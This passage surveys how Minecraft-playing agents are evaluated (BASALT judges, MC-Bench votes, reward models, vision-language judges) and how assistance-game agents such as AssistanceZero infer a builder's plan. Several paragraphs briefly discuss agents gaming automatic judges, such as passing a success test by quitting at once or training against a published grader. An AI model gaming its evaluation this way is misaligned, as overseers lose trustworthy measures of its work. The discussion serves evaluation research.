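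By this measure, GoUp was almost as good at building houses as people were, but the 2022 judges rated the experts' houses far higher. Both results can be true because a plain box and a handsome cottage count equally towards a success rate if both pass, while a judge comparing them will usually prefer the cottage. Ryu and colleagues give their criteria for caves and waterfalls but not for houses, so it is unclear whether a house in the wrong style could pass.

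The 2022 judges' answers to the more specific questions give some idea of what a success rate doesn't measure. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues analysed these answers for the two experts, GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent. On the waterfall task, GoUp created waterfalls at a rate closer to the experts' than the other programs did, but it did badly on everything else, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture.

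Ryu and colleagues found that GoUp's agent would empty its bucket and then freeze once it was underwater, which may explain some of the bad pictures. They counted a waterfall as a success only if it was in view at the end, and GoUp succeeded in 36% of attempts.

Part of the contrast in *BEDD* may come from how the organisers asked the questions, though. Judges said whether each player had created a waterfall, so the answer didn't depend on the other video. For location and picture quality, they said which of the two players had done better. The software tended to pair agents with similar ratings, so GoUp may have met the experts more often than the weaker programs did. If so, its results on the comparative questions would understate how well it did. The samples are also small, with 394 comparisons across all four tasks, or roughly a hundred per task for six agents.

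None of the learning-based programs outperformed the experts on any of the eight specific questions about the village house, or on any of the questions for the other tasks. GoUp, which lost to the experts overall, therefore did not beat them in any single respect either, such as tidiness or choice of site.

Milani and colleagues expect the random agent to do well at avoiding harm and poorly on every other question, so they suggest using it to test whether judges' answers are sensible. Most blocks in Minecraft break only if a player keeps hitting them for a while, and an agent that presses buttons at random will rarely aim at one block for long enough. It is also unlikely to get far from where it started. GoUp had to walk through the village, dig and place blocks, all of which gave it chances to damage something, so a low rate of harm is impressive only in an agent that also built a house.

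The questions about the animal pen were more concrete. Judges checked whether the pen was closed, whether it had a gate, whether it stood next to a house, and whether it held at least two animals of one type and no others. They also compared how well the players searched for animals and penned them. Ryu and colleagues recorded success for GoUp in only two of eleven worlds (18%).

Milani and colleagues also used a program to label the judges' written explanations as positive, neutral or negative. About 92% of explanations were positive when the pair included one of the experts, compared with 74% for GoUp and 63% for the random agent. The difference between GoUp and the random agent was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, even though their ratings are far apart. This is probably because each explanation discusses two players, so praise for one also counts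 towards the other. The judges' direct verdicts are much better evidence about the agents.

### Public votes on builds by language models

Since 2025, members of the public have also been comparing Minecraft builds by language models. TechCrunch's *A high schooler built a website that lets you challenge AI models* (2025) describes MC-Bench, a site started by Adi Singh, then a high school senior. Two models respond to the same prompt, and visitors vote for the better build without knowing which model made it, so they can't simply vote for a company they like.

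The prompts include "a hot dog" and "a coffee mug", according to The Coding Love's *This site pits AIs against each other to build Minecraft models*, and the models respond by writing code that generates the build. FavTutor reproduces posts from the project in March 2025 which explain that models sometimes write an elegant algorithm to place the blocks. For "a fancy colorful unicorn", GPT-4.5 instead placed the blocks directly.

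GoUp's programmers designed the house in advance, and their agent had to find a site and build it with a mouse and keyboard. On MC-Bench, the model has to come up with the design, but it doesn't have to walk anywhere or line up walls, and there is no village to match or damage. A model that wins MC-Bench votes may be good at shapes and colours but unable to build a house in the game, so its rating can't be compared with a BASALT score.

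When two houses were equally poor, BASALT's judges could only call a draw, the same verdict they would give two equally good houses. MineBench, a later project inspired by MC-Bench, lets voters comparing Minecraft-style builds choose A, B, a tie, or "both bad". The first three choices change the models' ratings, while "both bad" votes are counted separately.

MineBench also ranks models with few votes more cautiously, by subtracting twice the uncertainty from each model's rating. A model rated 1,600 with an uncertainty of 50 counts as 1,500, and a new model rated 1,650 with an uncertainty of 150 counts as 1,350. The ranking is still relative, like BASALT's, so only the separate count would show if all the builds were bad.

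## Can an automatic measure replace the judges?

Some Minecraft tasks don't need judges. In *Mine Odyssey*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) sent AI agents on errands through Minecraft copies of real places such as Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. A program read each agent's position once a second and counted a stop as visited when the agent came within 3.5 blocks of it, at roughly the right height. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the 180 tasks.

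A position check can't measure how good a house is, and human judging is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for other substitutes. The most promising are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They often agree with people when people have a clear preference. There is much less evidence on how they compare houses that people find about equally good, and BASALT's judges saw many such pairs.

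### Counting what the agent does

The simplest measures come straight from the recordings. Besides right-clicks, Milani and colleagues suggest tracking how long an attempt lasts and how often the agent presses a movement key. The normal range depends on the task. Human players needed about 180 right-clicks for a house, but only 20 to 40 for a waterfall or an animal pen. If an agent's numbers are far from the human ones, something has probably gone wrong.

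Even together, numbers close to the human ones are very weak evidence that an agent did the task well. An agent could wander through the village for six and a half minutes, placing a plank about every two seconds, and match the human figures for time, movement and clicks without building a house.

Milani and colleagues also score the human recordings automatically, counting an attempt as successful if the player ended the session rather than dying or running out of time. Players passed this test in 92% of the house recordings. The test works fairly well because the players were paid contractors who were trying to do the task, but it still counts some failures as successes and some successes as failures. One cave recording ends in under two seconds, probably because of a misclick, and counts as a success. In 67 others, the player found a cave but kept exploring without ending the session.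 An agent rewarded for passing this test could pass by quitting immediately.

Researchers can also measure the finished build. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (2021) measured whole settlements generated by programs, using metrics such as density and the number of block types. The correlation between those two was only 0.07, so they can't both follow a jury's opinion closely. Sean Butler, who judged a contest for such programs, wrote in *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021) that simple evaluation functions could not assess complex aesthetic objects like settlements, and probably would not be able to for some time.

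### A reward model that was right 80% of the time

A researcher who doesn't know what to count can train a neural network to learn it from examples. NotYourRL, the team that came third in BASALT in 2021, trained a network called a reward model, which took in a short clip of play and produced a number. It predicted that the clip with the higher number was better. In the usual version of this method, the predicted probability that clip A beats clip B is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the clips' numbers. A lead of 1.4 therefore means a probability of about 80%. Training adjusts the network to bring these probabilities closer to the correct answers. The team then trained an agent to earn a high predicted reward, took clips from its new attempts and repeated the process.

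People were supposed to provide the correct answers by comparing clips, but Shah and colleagues report that the team ran short of time and generated them with three rules instead. The rules always ranked a clip of a human player above a clip of the agent, and a clip of the agent above a clip of a program acting at random. They also ranked a clip from later in an attempt above an earlier one, which assumes that most of the useful work appears towards the end.

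The reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team left the reward model out of their final entry, an agent trained only to imitate human players.

The 80% measures agreement with the three rules, so it doesn't show that the network had learned what people like in a house. The network could have used shortcuts, since human players probably move the camera more smoothly than an agent does, and a late clip is more likely to show placed blocks. If seven in ten pairs compared a human with a program, a network that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score 85% without having learned anything about building.

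An agent that builds badly needs to learn that a crooked wall is better than a heap of planks, and that a wall with a doorway is better still. The first two rules never compare one of the agent's attempts with another. The third does, but it always favours the later clip, even if the agent spent that time knocking down its own wall. Because human house recordings end with a slow turn to show off the building, a network trained with this rule could also learn to reward the turn. Shah and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but may have contained too little information about the task.

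They expect that real human feedback would have made the reward model more useful. That is plausible, but the 2022 competition gives it little support. KAIROS used people's preferences between videos that year and finished slightly below the behaviour-cloning baseline, although its agent also differed from NotYourRL's in other ways.

### The tone of the judges' explanations

Another candidate is the tone of the explanations that BASALT's judges wrote in 2022. The appendix to Milani and colleagues' paper gives the shares that their program labelled positive, neutral and negative in comparisons involving each agent (a table in the main text has the neutral and negative shares the other way round):

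| Agent | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Average TrueSkill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human 2 | 91.8% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 2.43 |
| Expert human 1 | 91.6% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 73.8% | 7.5% | 18.7% | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 65.7% | 9.4% | 24.9% | 0.13 |
| Behaviour-cloning baseline | 65.0% | 9.0% | 26.0% | −0.32 |
| Random agent | 63.2% | 8.3% | 28.5% | −1.35 |

The positive shares put all six agents in the same order as TrueSkill does, but the differences at the bottom are tiny. The baseline's TrueSkill score is 1.03 above the random agent's, about as large as the gap between GoUp and the baseline. Its positive share is less than two percentage points above the random agent's, which could easily be chance (p = 0.74). Somebody using tone alone could tell that the experts were better than the programs, but not that the baseline was better than the random agent.

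Tone also depends on the task. About 80% of explanations were positive for caves but only 57% for animal pens, so an agent that judges happened to see more often in the pen task would look worse. The measure can't replace judges anyway, because they write the explanations it uses.

### Rules that check the result

Some later benchmarks have gone back to scoring agents by explicit rules. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) break each Minecraft task into milestones that a program can verify, such as holding a certain item or having enough objects inside a marked box. To test the milestones, they asked people to watch Claude Opus 4.6 attempt the tasks and rate each attempt on a five-point scale. The average rating was close to 4 when the agent had passed every milestone and below 3 when it had passed none.

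This is decent evidence that the rules can separate success from failure, but it doesn't show that they can rank two successful attempts, because both would pass every rule. A language model wrote the rules, and people had to check them before anyone could rely on them. Ju and colleagues generated 1,039 tasks and kept the 813 that passed human review. One ground for rejection was a milestone that didn't match its goal.

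In *MineCEraft*, Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) use a rule-based program to check whether a build has the right materials, size and shape and whether any blocks float in the air. They also use a simulation to estimate how much stress the structure would be under. They point out that a build that fails a check has broken a stated requirement, but one that passes them all may still be poor.

One of their own tasks, for example, asks for the largest possible single-room cabin from 56 planks. Their ideal answer is a hollow cube four blocks wide with a two-by-two-by-two space inside. The complete shell takes all 64 − 8 = 56 planks and has no doorway. Language models often found this solution, but none of the human participants did. If a BASALT judge were asked which of two players had built something "most like a house", they would probably not choose the one who built a sealed box.

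Rules like these could still save judges time. If a program detects that an agent has placed no blocks near the village, a judge has little reason to watch the video.

### Vision-language models as judges

Researchers can ask a vision-language model the same questions they ask people. *Creative Agents* (2023) did this early on by showing OpenAI's GPT-4V pictures of two Minecraft buildings and asking which was better. It instructed the model to consider whether each building matched the request, how it looked, and whether it had rooms and entrances. It also asked the model to consider whether the agent could create "large and complex buildings", which would count against a small hut that suited its village. A picture of the finished building also wouldn't show whether the agent had caused harm elsewhere, such as by letting the neighbours' cows escape.

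Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) use video in *MCU*. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognising errors and creativity. It then looks at one in every thirty frames of the video and gives the attempt one of five marks under each heading, from 0 (very poor) to 1 (excellent). The researchers compare two attempts by their marks.

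The researchers compared the model's picks with those of 20 expert Minecraft players, using 500 recordings of people and agents attempting 60 tasks. When comparing two videos, the players could choose either one, call a tie or say that both were bad. The researchers kept only the 236 pairs where a player had picked a winner, and used the F1 score to measure agreement. F1 combines the share of the model's picks that were right with the share of the right answers it found, and a perfect score is 100.

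The paper's headline figure of 91.5% agreement is the average F1 over the six headings. The score for task progress, the heading closest to BASALT's overall question, was 84. It was 85 on building tasks but only 62 on crafting. MineCLIP, an older tool that matches images with text and was fine-tuned on Minecraft video, scored 45 on building. There were five kinds of task, so the building score is probably based on only a few dozen pairs.

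Leaving out the ties makes the test much easier. BASALT's judges called a draw in 44% of house comparisons in 2022, and a test built this way would have excluded all of those. If GPT-4o had picked a winner in each one, its choices would have implied differences that the judges didn't see. The results don't show how often that would happen.

Zheng and colleagues also collected 227 ratings of single videos. For task progress, the model's ratings correlated with the players' at 0.78, compared with 0.83 between two players rating the same video. For creativity, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.69. This is the strongest evidence for automatic judging in Minecraft, because the model agreed with players almost as much as players agreed with each other. However, the ratings covered about 50 different tasks, and some of the correlation may come from recognising that agents do well on easy tasks and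 badly on hard ones, which is easier than ranking several agents on the same task.

The researchers also used an old model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a current one may well do better. Studies outside Minecraft give some idea of how other models compare with people. *PlaySuite* (2026) had models and people rate progress in videos of small independent games. *FLOORA* (2026) compared a model's choices between floor plans with architects' preferences, and *BrowserArena* (2025) had models judge pairs of agents that carry out tasks on websites.

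| Study | Material | Sample | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Minecraft videos, pairs with a clear winner | 236 pairs | F1 of 84 for task progress |
| *PlaySuite* | Game videos, rated on five levels of progress | 60 videos, 6 people | Within one level in 90.4% of comparisons |
| *FLOORA* | Pairs of floor plans | About 10,000 pairs | 77.5% |
| *BrowserArena* | Pairs of web agents, ties allowed | 25 tasks | 68% for GPT-4o, 58% for o4-mini |

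These figures aren't comparable. Being within one level on a five-level scale is a generous standard, which two people choosing levels at random would meet 52% of the time. But the people in *PlaySuite* agreed with one another this closely only 93.0% of the time, so the model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, came close to the human level. The choice of model mattered a lot, since the larger Gemma-4-31B reached only 77.3% on the same videos.

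### Where the models go wrong

A person watching the same video would be unlikely to make some of these errors. *WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) had language models write code for a floating island made of blocks, similar to Minecraft, and used a vision-language model to help grade the results. In one world, the grading model reported falling rain even though no pixel changed between frames. It had presumably detected something that looked like rain and inferred that it was moving. In another, it described four pictures of the seasons as identical although their colours differed measurably. Bakshi therefore uses pixel measurements to overrule the model wherever possible.

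Giving a model images as well as text can lower its agreement with people. In *BrowserArena*, GPT-4o's judgments matched people's 68% of the time when it had both a written log of what the agents did and moving images of their screens. Agreement rose to 79% with the log alone and fell to 48% with the images alone, even though its stated confidence was higher with only the images. The sample is small and the model is old, but the result suggests that automatic judging may be unreliable for BASALT, where judges have little besides video. *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (2026) also found that models still struggled with complex scenes in the racing game Wreckfest, and that their accuracy depended on the resolution and number of frames.

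A model that reads an agent's code can make the opposite mistake and give credit for things that never appear. Bakshi tested this by disabling features of the islands. A grader that only read the code still gave full marks for four out of five disabled features, because their code was still in the file. Bakshi's combined method, which also explores the running world, did better but still awarded 3.55 of the 7.11 points available for the disabled features. An early version that searched for keywords did worse, scoring a one-line file of words like "pine" and "lava" as highly as a real world.

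An automatic measure can also misjudge the size of the gaps between agents. *BrickBench* (2026) collected 4,080 judgements from 102 people on pairs of toy-brick models designed by AI agents, and compared the resulting ratings with those from a vision-language model. The vision-language model's preferences were more decisive than the people's, so the researchers had to rescale its ratings by a constant factor to match. Suppose people prefer one design 65% of the time and the model prefers it 80% of the time. Both rank the same design first, but its lead on the rating scale is more than twice as large with the model's judgements. BASALT averaged scores over four tasks, so the size of each lead helped decide who won. A model whose preferences were too decisive for waterfalls, and less so for houses, could change the winner even if it ranked the agents correctly on every task.

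The order of two candidates can also affect a model's judgement, so *FLOORA* runs each comparison in both orders. Bakshi cites evidence that language models favour output from their own family. That bias would matter most when the builders are also language models, as on MC-Bench.

### How far automation could go

Milani and colleagues want automatic evaluation to complement human judges. Their rules for using BASALT as a benchmark require people to do the final evaluation, but they hope others will use the 3,049 published comparisons to train models that predict which agent a judge would prefer. Such models could give developers quick feedback and reduce the number of human judgements needed.

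There is a good case for going further. In a test on 30 samples, Zheng and colleagues found their automatic method 8.1 times cheaper than human labelling and 4.8 times faster. It is also easier to repeat, because the same model can judge a new agent alongside all the old ones, whereas a new group of people may have different tastes. A program can go through a whole twelve-minute video, which many of BASALT's judges probably didn't do. The organisers could also give it the game's own data, so that it could detect events the video doesn't show, such as a cow escaping behind the agent. On a question like whether the agent harmed the village, such a system might well be more accurate than human judges.

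The main difficulty, which Shah also raised about scoring programs, is that competitors could use a published automatic judge as a reward function. They can try to fool people too, but they can't run a human judge a million times during training. *FLOORA* used one model to give rewards during training and a different one for evaluation, because an agent trained on a model's rewards will look better than it is when the same model grades it. Keeping BASALT's automatic judge secret would help in the same way, though competitors could still train against a similar model.

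BASALT's published data would allow a much better test than those done so far. Researchers could show a current model the same pairs of videos that the judges saw, including the draws, and report its agreement with the judges separately for each task. They would also need a second human verdict on some of the pairs to measure how often people agree about houses. If the model agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, there would be little reason to keep paying for thousands of human verdicts, and a small sample of them could be used to check for drift. Until then, the evidence supports using a model to choose between early versions of an agent, and people to decide which finished agent builds the better house.

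## How does an assistance-game agent infer what a builder wants?

BASALT's agents worked on tasks that people had described in words. The assistant in the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) has to infer the plan for a house from what its partner builds and breaks. It has no description of the house, and it can't ask for one because the players can't exchange messages. If the partner lays a rectangle of stone on the grass, for instance, the ground inside probably needs digging out for a floor.

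### The formal game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states S (in MBAG, a state records every block, where the two players stand and what they carry)
- two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the assistant (R stands for robot)
- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, θ, holds for the whole game
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both players act
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which the players share
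- a probability distribution from which the game draws the first state and the goal
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the person can see the goal, θ. The person's policy, or rule for choosing actions, is πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), which depends on the current state s and the goal. The assistant's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | h), depends only on the history h of all states and actions so far. If two games have had the same history, the assistant must choose its next action in the same way in both, even if one partner wants a tower and the other a barn.

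Both players try to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step. The assistant needs the history because the current state can leave out evidence about the goal. An empty spot in a wall may be one nobody has reached yet, or one where the person has just removed a block.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described an early version of this model, which they called a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. They tested it with twelve graduate students. In one game, the student crossed a grid of rooms to fetch something such as wood or gold, and the assistant tried to open the right doors along the way. The assistant cut the students' actions by more than half. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25% of the actions, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

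Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits that the assistant had to learn. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modeled the person as a player who can choose to teach. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ.

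Suppose θ, the value of a paperclip, is 0.52. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to choose as they would alone learns only that θ is above 0.5. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of the person's own work by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2. Similarly, someone building a house might start a corner of the roof early to show the assistant where the roof goes.

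Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the assistant can play optimally using only the current state and its own belief, which is a probability for each possible goal, instead of consulting the whole history at every step. The person's best action can depend on that belief too. Laidlaw and colleagues assume for simplicity that the person considers only the state and the plan, which rules out teaching tailored to what the assistant has misunderstood.

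Finding the optimal policies is very hard. In the 2016 version, a planner has to choose what the person would do next under every possible goal at once. With five actions and ten goals, a single step has 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor without losing the optimal solution in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

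*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what algorithms can guarantee when the players meet repeatedly. Over many rounds, the paper's efficient algorithms guarantee close to 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned, and guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out doing better on a game as regular as building houses.

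### A house as the hidden goal

MBAG's 11 by 10 by 10 grid has 1,100 locations, and each holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions. Placing and breaking account for only about 12,100 of these, so the total seems to include giving blocks to the other player, which was pointless in the version they studied because both players had unlimited blocks. Most actions are impossible at any given moment because players can reach only nearby locations.

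There are around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty. The goals used are houses from CraftAssist, a dataset of Minecraft houses built by people who were told only to build any house. Laidlaw and colleagues required an empty border one block wide, which limited houses to 9 by 8 by 8 blocks, and they shrank houses up to twice that size to fit. They tested the assistant on houses it had not seen in training.

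An assistant couldn't consider 10⁴⁰⁰ goals one at a time, but houses are predictable enough that a few blocks can make most of the possible plans very unlikely. Walls usually continue in a straight line, and roofs cover the space between them. The assistant can also do some useful work, such as digging out a floor, when it knows only the outline of the house. It needs to know exactly what the person wants before adding the final decorations.

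The players share a reward equal to the fall in edit distance, which is the smallest number of place and break actions still needed to complete the plan θ. If s is the state before both players act and s′ is the state afterwards, the reward is d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ). (Laidlaw and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalise correct blocks.) Suppose a house is 100 actions from completion. If both players place a correct block, the distance falls to 98 and the reward is 2. If one places a correct block and the other places a block where there should be air, the distance stays at 100 and the reward is 0.

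Without discounting, the rewards over a whole game add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so an assistant can't gain points by repeatedly placing and breaking the same block. But an assistant that did nothing would earn as much as an excellent one if its partner finished the house alone before time ran out. The discount factor creates the incentive to help. Laidlaw and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a correct block placed twenty steps from now is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, times as much as one placed now.

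### When a guess is worth acting on

Suppose a location should hold stone with probability p and should otherwise stay empty. Placing stone there earns +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. At p = 0.7 this is +0.4, and at p = 0.3 it is −0.4. Doing nothing earns 0, so the assistant should place the stone only if p is above one half.

The assistant could also wait for more evidence. Suppose p is 0.6 and the partner's behaviour will reveal in five steps whether the stone belongs there, when a reward is worth 0.95⁵, or 0.77, of its present value. If the assistant waits and places the stone only if it belongs, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.46. If it places the stone now and removes it later if necessary, its expected reward is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.51. Acting now is slightly better, and the threshold remains one half however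 long the wait, because the assistant regains the lost point when it removes a misplaced stone.

This calculation understates the downside of guessing. A wrong guess takes two turns that the assistant could have used elsewhere, one to place the block and one to remove it. If the partner removes the block instead, the partner loses time. The reward also has no term for annoyance. So an assistant with other useful work to do should usually wait until p is well above one half.

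*MindZero* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a simpler game, where a helper must work out which two coloured blocks a person wants to bring together. If the helper waits too long, there is little left for it to do, but helping towards the wrong goal and then changing course can be very wasteful. One of Fern and colleagues' methods scores each action by its average value across the possible goals, weighted by the probability of each goal. With this method, the assistant often does nothing when the goal is very unclear.

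The threshold also depends on how the game scores a block of the wrong type. If a location should hold wood and the assistant places stone, someone has to break the stone before placing the wood, so by edit distance the assistant should lose a point. An appendix by Laidlaw and colleagues gives the reward as 0 instead. Suppose a location has a 40% chance of being stone, 35% of being wood and 25% of being empty. Placing stone has an expected reward of −0.20 if the wrong type loses a point, but +0.15 if its reward is 0. With a reward of 0, an assistant that is sure a block belongs there has no reason to wait until it knows which type.

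### Learning from one broken block

In a video from Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant has built stone walls one block too high. When its partner breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps break the rest. Under Bayes' rule, a single broken block can be enough evidence for the assistant to infer that its partner doesn't want the other extra blocks either.

Suppose the wall is four blocks high and the assistant's belief covers three possibilities. The plan may call for a wall three blocks high, a wall four blocks high, or a wall four blocks high with a gap at the exact spot where the partner is about to break a block. To update the belief, the assistant multiplies each prior probability by the chance that the partner would break this block now if that possibility were true, then divides by the total. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

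| The plan calls for | Belief before | Chance of this break | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wall three high | 25% | 2% | 0.0050 | 75% |
| A wall four high | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 | 10% |
| A wall four high with a gap here | 5% | 2% | 0.0010 | 15% |

The chances in the third column are all small because the partner could take many other actions, but the agent's inference depends on the ratio between them. People rarely break a block that belongs in the plan, so this break is twenty times as likely if the block is wrong as if it is right.

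Before the partner breaks the block, removing a neighbouring block from the top row has an expected reward of 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5, so the assistant should leave it alone. Afterwards, the expected reward is about +0.5, so the assistant should start removing the row. If the partner also breaks the neighbouring block, the plan with a single gap becomes very unlikely, and the probability of a three-high wall rises to about 98%.

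Placing a block is often weaker evidence than breaking one, because many plans may have a block in the same place. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example where this leaves the person unable to correct a robot. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. As in MBAG, a correct block earns +1 and a wrong one −1.

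Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives that shape a probability of only 25% and expects one block at the side and one on top. The person places a block at the side. Somebody who wanted the other shape would have done this half the time, since either block could go first. The robot's belief in the correct shape rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%, which is still below one half, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot places its block at the side, with the same result. The person can't prevent this if the robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability of more than two thirds.

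Lazarski and Fisac solve the problem by having the robot assume that people choose actions partly to inform it. The robot treats a block at the side as a signal for the side-by-side shape, because somebody who wanted the other shape could have started with the top block, which fits only that shape. This works in their example, but it relies on the person and the robot interpreting actions in the same way. MBAG players can also break the wrong block and carry on, an option that Lazarski and Fisac's analysis leaves out.

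### Why PPO learned to build almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for training agents by trial and error. The agent plays many games, and PPO slightly raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. During training, the assistant played alongside a simulated builder, a program that could see the plan and had learned to copy recorded human actions.

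PPO could easily train an agent to build a house from a plan it could see, but when the plan was hidden, the standard version built 0.0% of the house on average. Early in training, an assistant places blocks more or less at random. If one block in twenty is right, the average reward for placing a block is 2 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.9, so the easiest way to improve is to stop building. The assistant then rarely produces the examples of good building it needs to learn from.

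The shared reward makes learning even harder, because PPO evaluates an action by the rewards that follow it, including those the simulated builder earns or loses. A correct block placed just before the builder makes several mistakes may be followed by less reward than a wrong block placed just before the builder does well. This noise averages out over enough games, but it makes the small benefit of a sensible guess harder to detect.

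Laidlaw and colleagues tried removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for choosing the right material wherever it placed a block that belonged to the house. With all three changes, the assistant built about 7% of the house. Rewarding it only for its own actions meant it was no longer playing an assistance game, since it gained nothing when its partner succeeded.

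The experiments covered 21 combinations of settings. One of them produced an assistant with a share of −14.4%, meaning that it did more harm than good. With the best of the other settings, training the PPO network to predict the plan as a side task lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. Besides learning to predict the plan, the assistant evidently also needed a good way to turn its predictions into actions.

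### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses a move by trying out possible continuations, which it can do because the rules of the game determine the result of every move. An MBAG assistant is missing two pieces of information that it would need to look ahead in this way. It doesn't know what its partner will do next, or whether a block it is thinking of placing belongs in the plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both. The network reads the history and has four outputs, which the researchers call heads:

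- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The goal head gives a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The human action head gives a probability for each action the partner could take next.

The assistant uses these predictions in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each run of the search goes through five steps:

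1. Choose an action for the assistant to try.
2. Draw an action for the partner from the human action head, and work out the state that would result.
3. Estimate the reward from the goal head's probabilities.
4. Repeat these steps until the search reaches a situation it hasn't tried before, and have the network evaluate it.
5. Use the rewards along the way and the network's value estimate to update the average result of every action on the path.

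In step 1, the search picks the action with the largest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average result the action has produced so far, P is the probability the policy head assigns to it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all actions from that point. The constant c, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search explores.

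For example, suppose the search has made 16 tries, 11 of placing stone and 5 of breaking a block. Placing stone has a Q of 0.6 and a P of 0.3, so it scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 4 / 12 = 0.70. Breaking the block has a Q of 0.5 and a P of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 + 0.4 × 4 / 6 = 0.77. The search tries breaking the block next, even though its results so far are worse, because it has been tried less often. The assistant made 100 tries for each decision during training and 20 in the tests, roughly the number an older graphics card could manage in real time. It then favours the action the search tried most often.

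When the simulated partner places a block, the search calculates the partner's reward from goal probabilities updated to reflect that placement. Suppose the goal head gives a location a 50% chance of being stone, and the partner then places stone there. With the original 50%, the expected reward would be 0. But the partner can see the plan, so the placement is evidence that stone belongs there, and the network may raise the probability to 95%, which gives an expected reward of +0.9. For the assistant's own blocks, the search uses the probability from before the placement, because the assistant's choice of block reveals nothing new about the plan.

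The goal head predicts each location separately, so it can't directly represent that a row of blocks is either all right or all wrong. This doesn't affect the expected reward of a single block, which depends only on that block's location. The network makes new predictions when the partner acts, so after the partner removes one block from a row, the probabilities for all its neighbours can change at once.

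### Training the four heads

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. AssistanceZero's loss has five parts, which the researchers weight, add up and average over the steps of recorded play:

| Part of the loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Differences between the policy head and the search's choices | 1 |
| Value | The squared error in the predicted future reward | 0.01 |
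| Goal | Giving the blocks in the true plan a low probability | 3 |
| Change in goal predictions | Moving away from the predictions made when the game took place | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | Giving the partner's actual action a low probability | 1 |

The goal and human action parts of the loss use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so the loss is high if the network is often confident and wrong. The training program can calculate the goal part because it chose the house and has the plan. It uses the plan only to correct the network after a prediction, never as an input. In the tests, the network is not given any answers.

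The policy part teaches the network to choose immediately the actions that the search would have found. A better policy makes the search more efficient, which gives the network better choices to copy. The fourth part counters the goal head's tendency to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. The policy part and the fourth part both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

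Laidlaw and colleagues tested two features of the assistant by removing them. Without the penalty for changing its goal predictions, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25% to 18%, although each figure had a margin of error of about five points. Without memory, the assistant contributed nothing useful. Memory presumably matters because the order in which a partner places and breaks blocks is good evidence of the plan. Memory hadn't helped the assistants trained with PPO, probably because they had learned too little from the reward to use the extra information.

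### What changed for the simulated builder

The researchers compared the assistants over 1,000 games each, using houses from the test set. Every assistant had the same partner, the simulated builder that it had trained with:

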